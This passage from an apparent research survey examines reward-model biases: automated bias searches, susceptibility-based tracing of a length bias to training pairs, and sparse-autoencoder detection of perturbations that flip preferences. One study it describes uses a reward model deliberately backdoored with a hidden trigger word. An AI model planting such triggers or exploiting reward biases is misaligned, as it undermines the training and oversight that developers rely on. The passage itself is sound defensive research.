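Other searches begin with a trained reward model. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases and repeatedly refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derives six possible biases from just 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored. Using a similar method in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that language models making hiring, loan and admissions decisions responded to features such as the formality of the writing without mentioning them in their reasoning.

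These methods can find biases that nobody has listed, but only after the model has been trained. They also depend on what the language model proposes, as UNMASK does.

### Tracing a bias to the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trace a known bias back to the comparisons that produce it. They estimate each training pair's *susceptibility*, which is how much some measure of the model's behaviour would change if that pair counted for more in training. Retraining the model once for every pair would be far too expensive, so they sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the data. The susceptibility for pair *j* is

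$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where φ is a copy's loss on some test, $\ell_j$ is its loss on pair *j* and *L* is its average loss on the training data.

Suppose three copies of the model have the same average training loss, but their losses on one pair are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On a test where the correct answer is the shorter one, their losses are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The better a copy fits the pair, the worse it does on the test. The covariance between the two sets of losses is about −0.013, so the susceptibility is +0.013, and giving the pair more weight should make the model worse at recognising short correct answers.

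Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 Skywork pairs, using a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They tested the model on RM-Bench, which gives each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer has it in Hard comparisons, and the styles match in Normal comparisons. They then calculated which weights on the training pairs should improve the Hard results while worsening the Easy ones, and retrained the model with those weights.

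| Accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| New weights, from 3 test measures | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| New weights, from 15 test measures | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The version with three measures lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons about safety questions that a model ought to answer. The researchers traced this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently because it treated them partly as examples of length bias. Restoring their weights to 1 cut the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3. Using 15 measures, which separated the subjects, also largely avoided the problem, but it reduced performance on RewardBench 2 more.

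This method can explain where a bias comes from, but it can't find biases nobody has thought of, because it needs a benchmark that already measures the bias. It also takes a lot of compute, about 2,000 GPU-hours. It comes close to correcting a bias in advance, however, because the weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also raised Hard accuracy by 13.6 points when the researchers used them to train a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain for a Llama model was only 2.8 points, so the weights did not carry over well to another model family.

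### Looking inside the model

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person can recognise, such as a list or an apology.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to four reward models. The researchers altered pairs of answers until a model reversed its correct preference. They either paraphrased the answers or added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. For one model that had been deliberately corrupted during training, they also used a hidden trigger word.

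They then trained classifiers to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. For paraphrases that fooled a Skywork model based on Llama, a classifier using the raw activity was right 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, while one using the autoencoder's features was right 94.6% of the time. The autoencoder calculates its features from the same activity, so the information was already there, and the autoencoder made it much easier to extract.

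Detecting a problem was easier than fixing it. Suppressing the suspicious features restored the correct preference for only 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs and lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score from 87.0% to 81.4%. A learned correction to the scores avoided that loss and restored the correct preference for 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs and 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases.

Wang and colleagues also describe SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to find and suppress features that respond to formatting. Its main version raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench by up to 10.3 points without retraining. But in both studies, the researchers first chose the kind of disturbance, then looked for features that responded to it.

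### What a ranking by ease could add

Measuring ease could help when a search produces more candidates than a developer can investigate. UNMASK, for example, found 163 significant features in Focus and 195 in Ties. Ease might also explain why RoBERTa ignored three patterns that BERT used, since a pattern can be easier for one model to extract than for another, even when the data are the same.

UNMASK's score does not include how easy a pattern is for a model to extract. Lovering and colleagues measured this ease but chose their features by hand. The two approaches look straightforward to combine, because each pattern that UNMASK finds comes with code that can label every example, and a description-length measurement needs those labels. A researcher could measure all ten MNLI patterns in BERT and RoBERTa before training either model on the task, then check whether the results predict which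 patterns each model uses.

A search of the data might have been enough to find the length shortcut. Wang and colleagues cite the finding from *A Long Way to Go* that the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. A feature marking the longer of two answers would therefore have an odds ratio between 1.6 and 2.9, above UNMASK's threshold of 1.5. However, the patterns UNMASK found in RewardBench 2 don't compare an answer with its rival, and a pattern such as "over 300 words" would probably have a weaker association. Even if length passed the threshold, that wouldn't show that it would matter more than the other features on the list.

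Researchers can't rank a feature by ease if it is missing from their list, but they might find some of the missing features in the model itself. They could train a sparse autoencoder on the starting language model, before any preference training, and see which features are more active in winning answers than in losing ones. The list would then include features the model already represents, even if no person or language model had thought to name them. This would help in cases like Clever Hans, where the horse easily noticed a cue that people could barely see. Some of the features would be hard to interpret, though, and preference training might create others that the starting model lacks.
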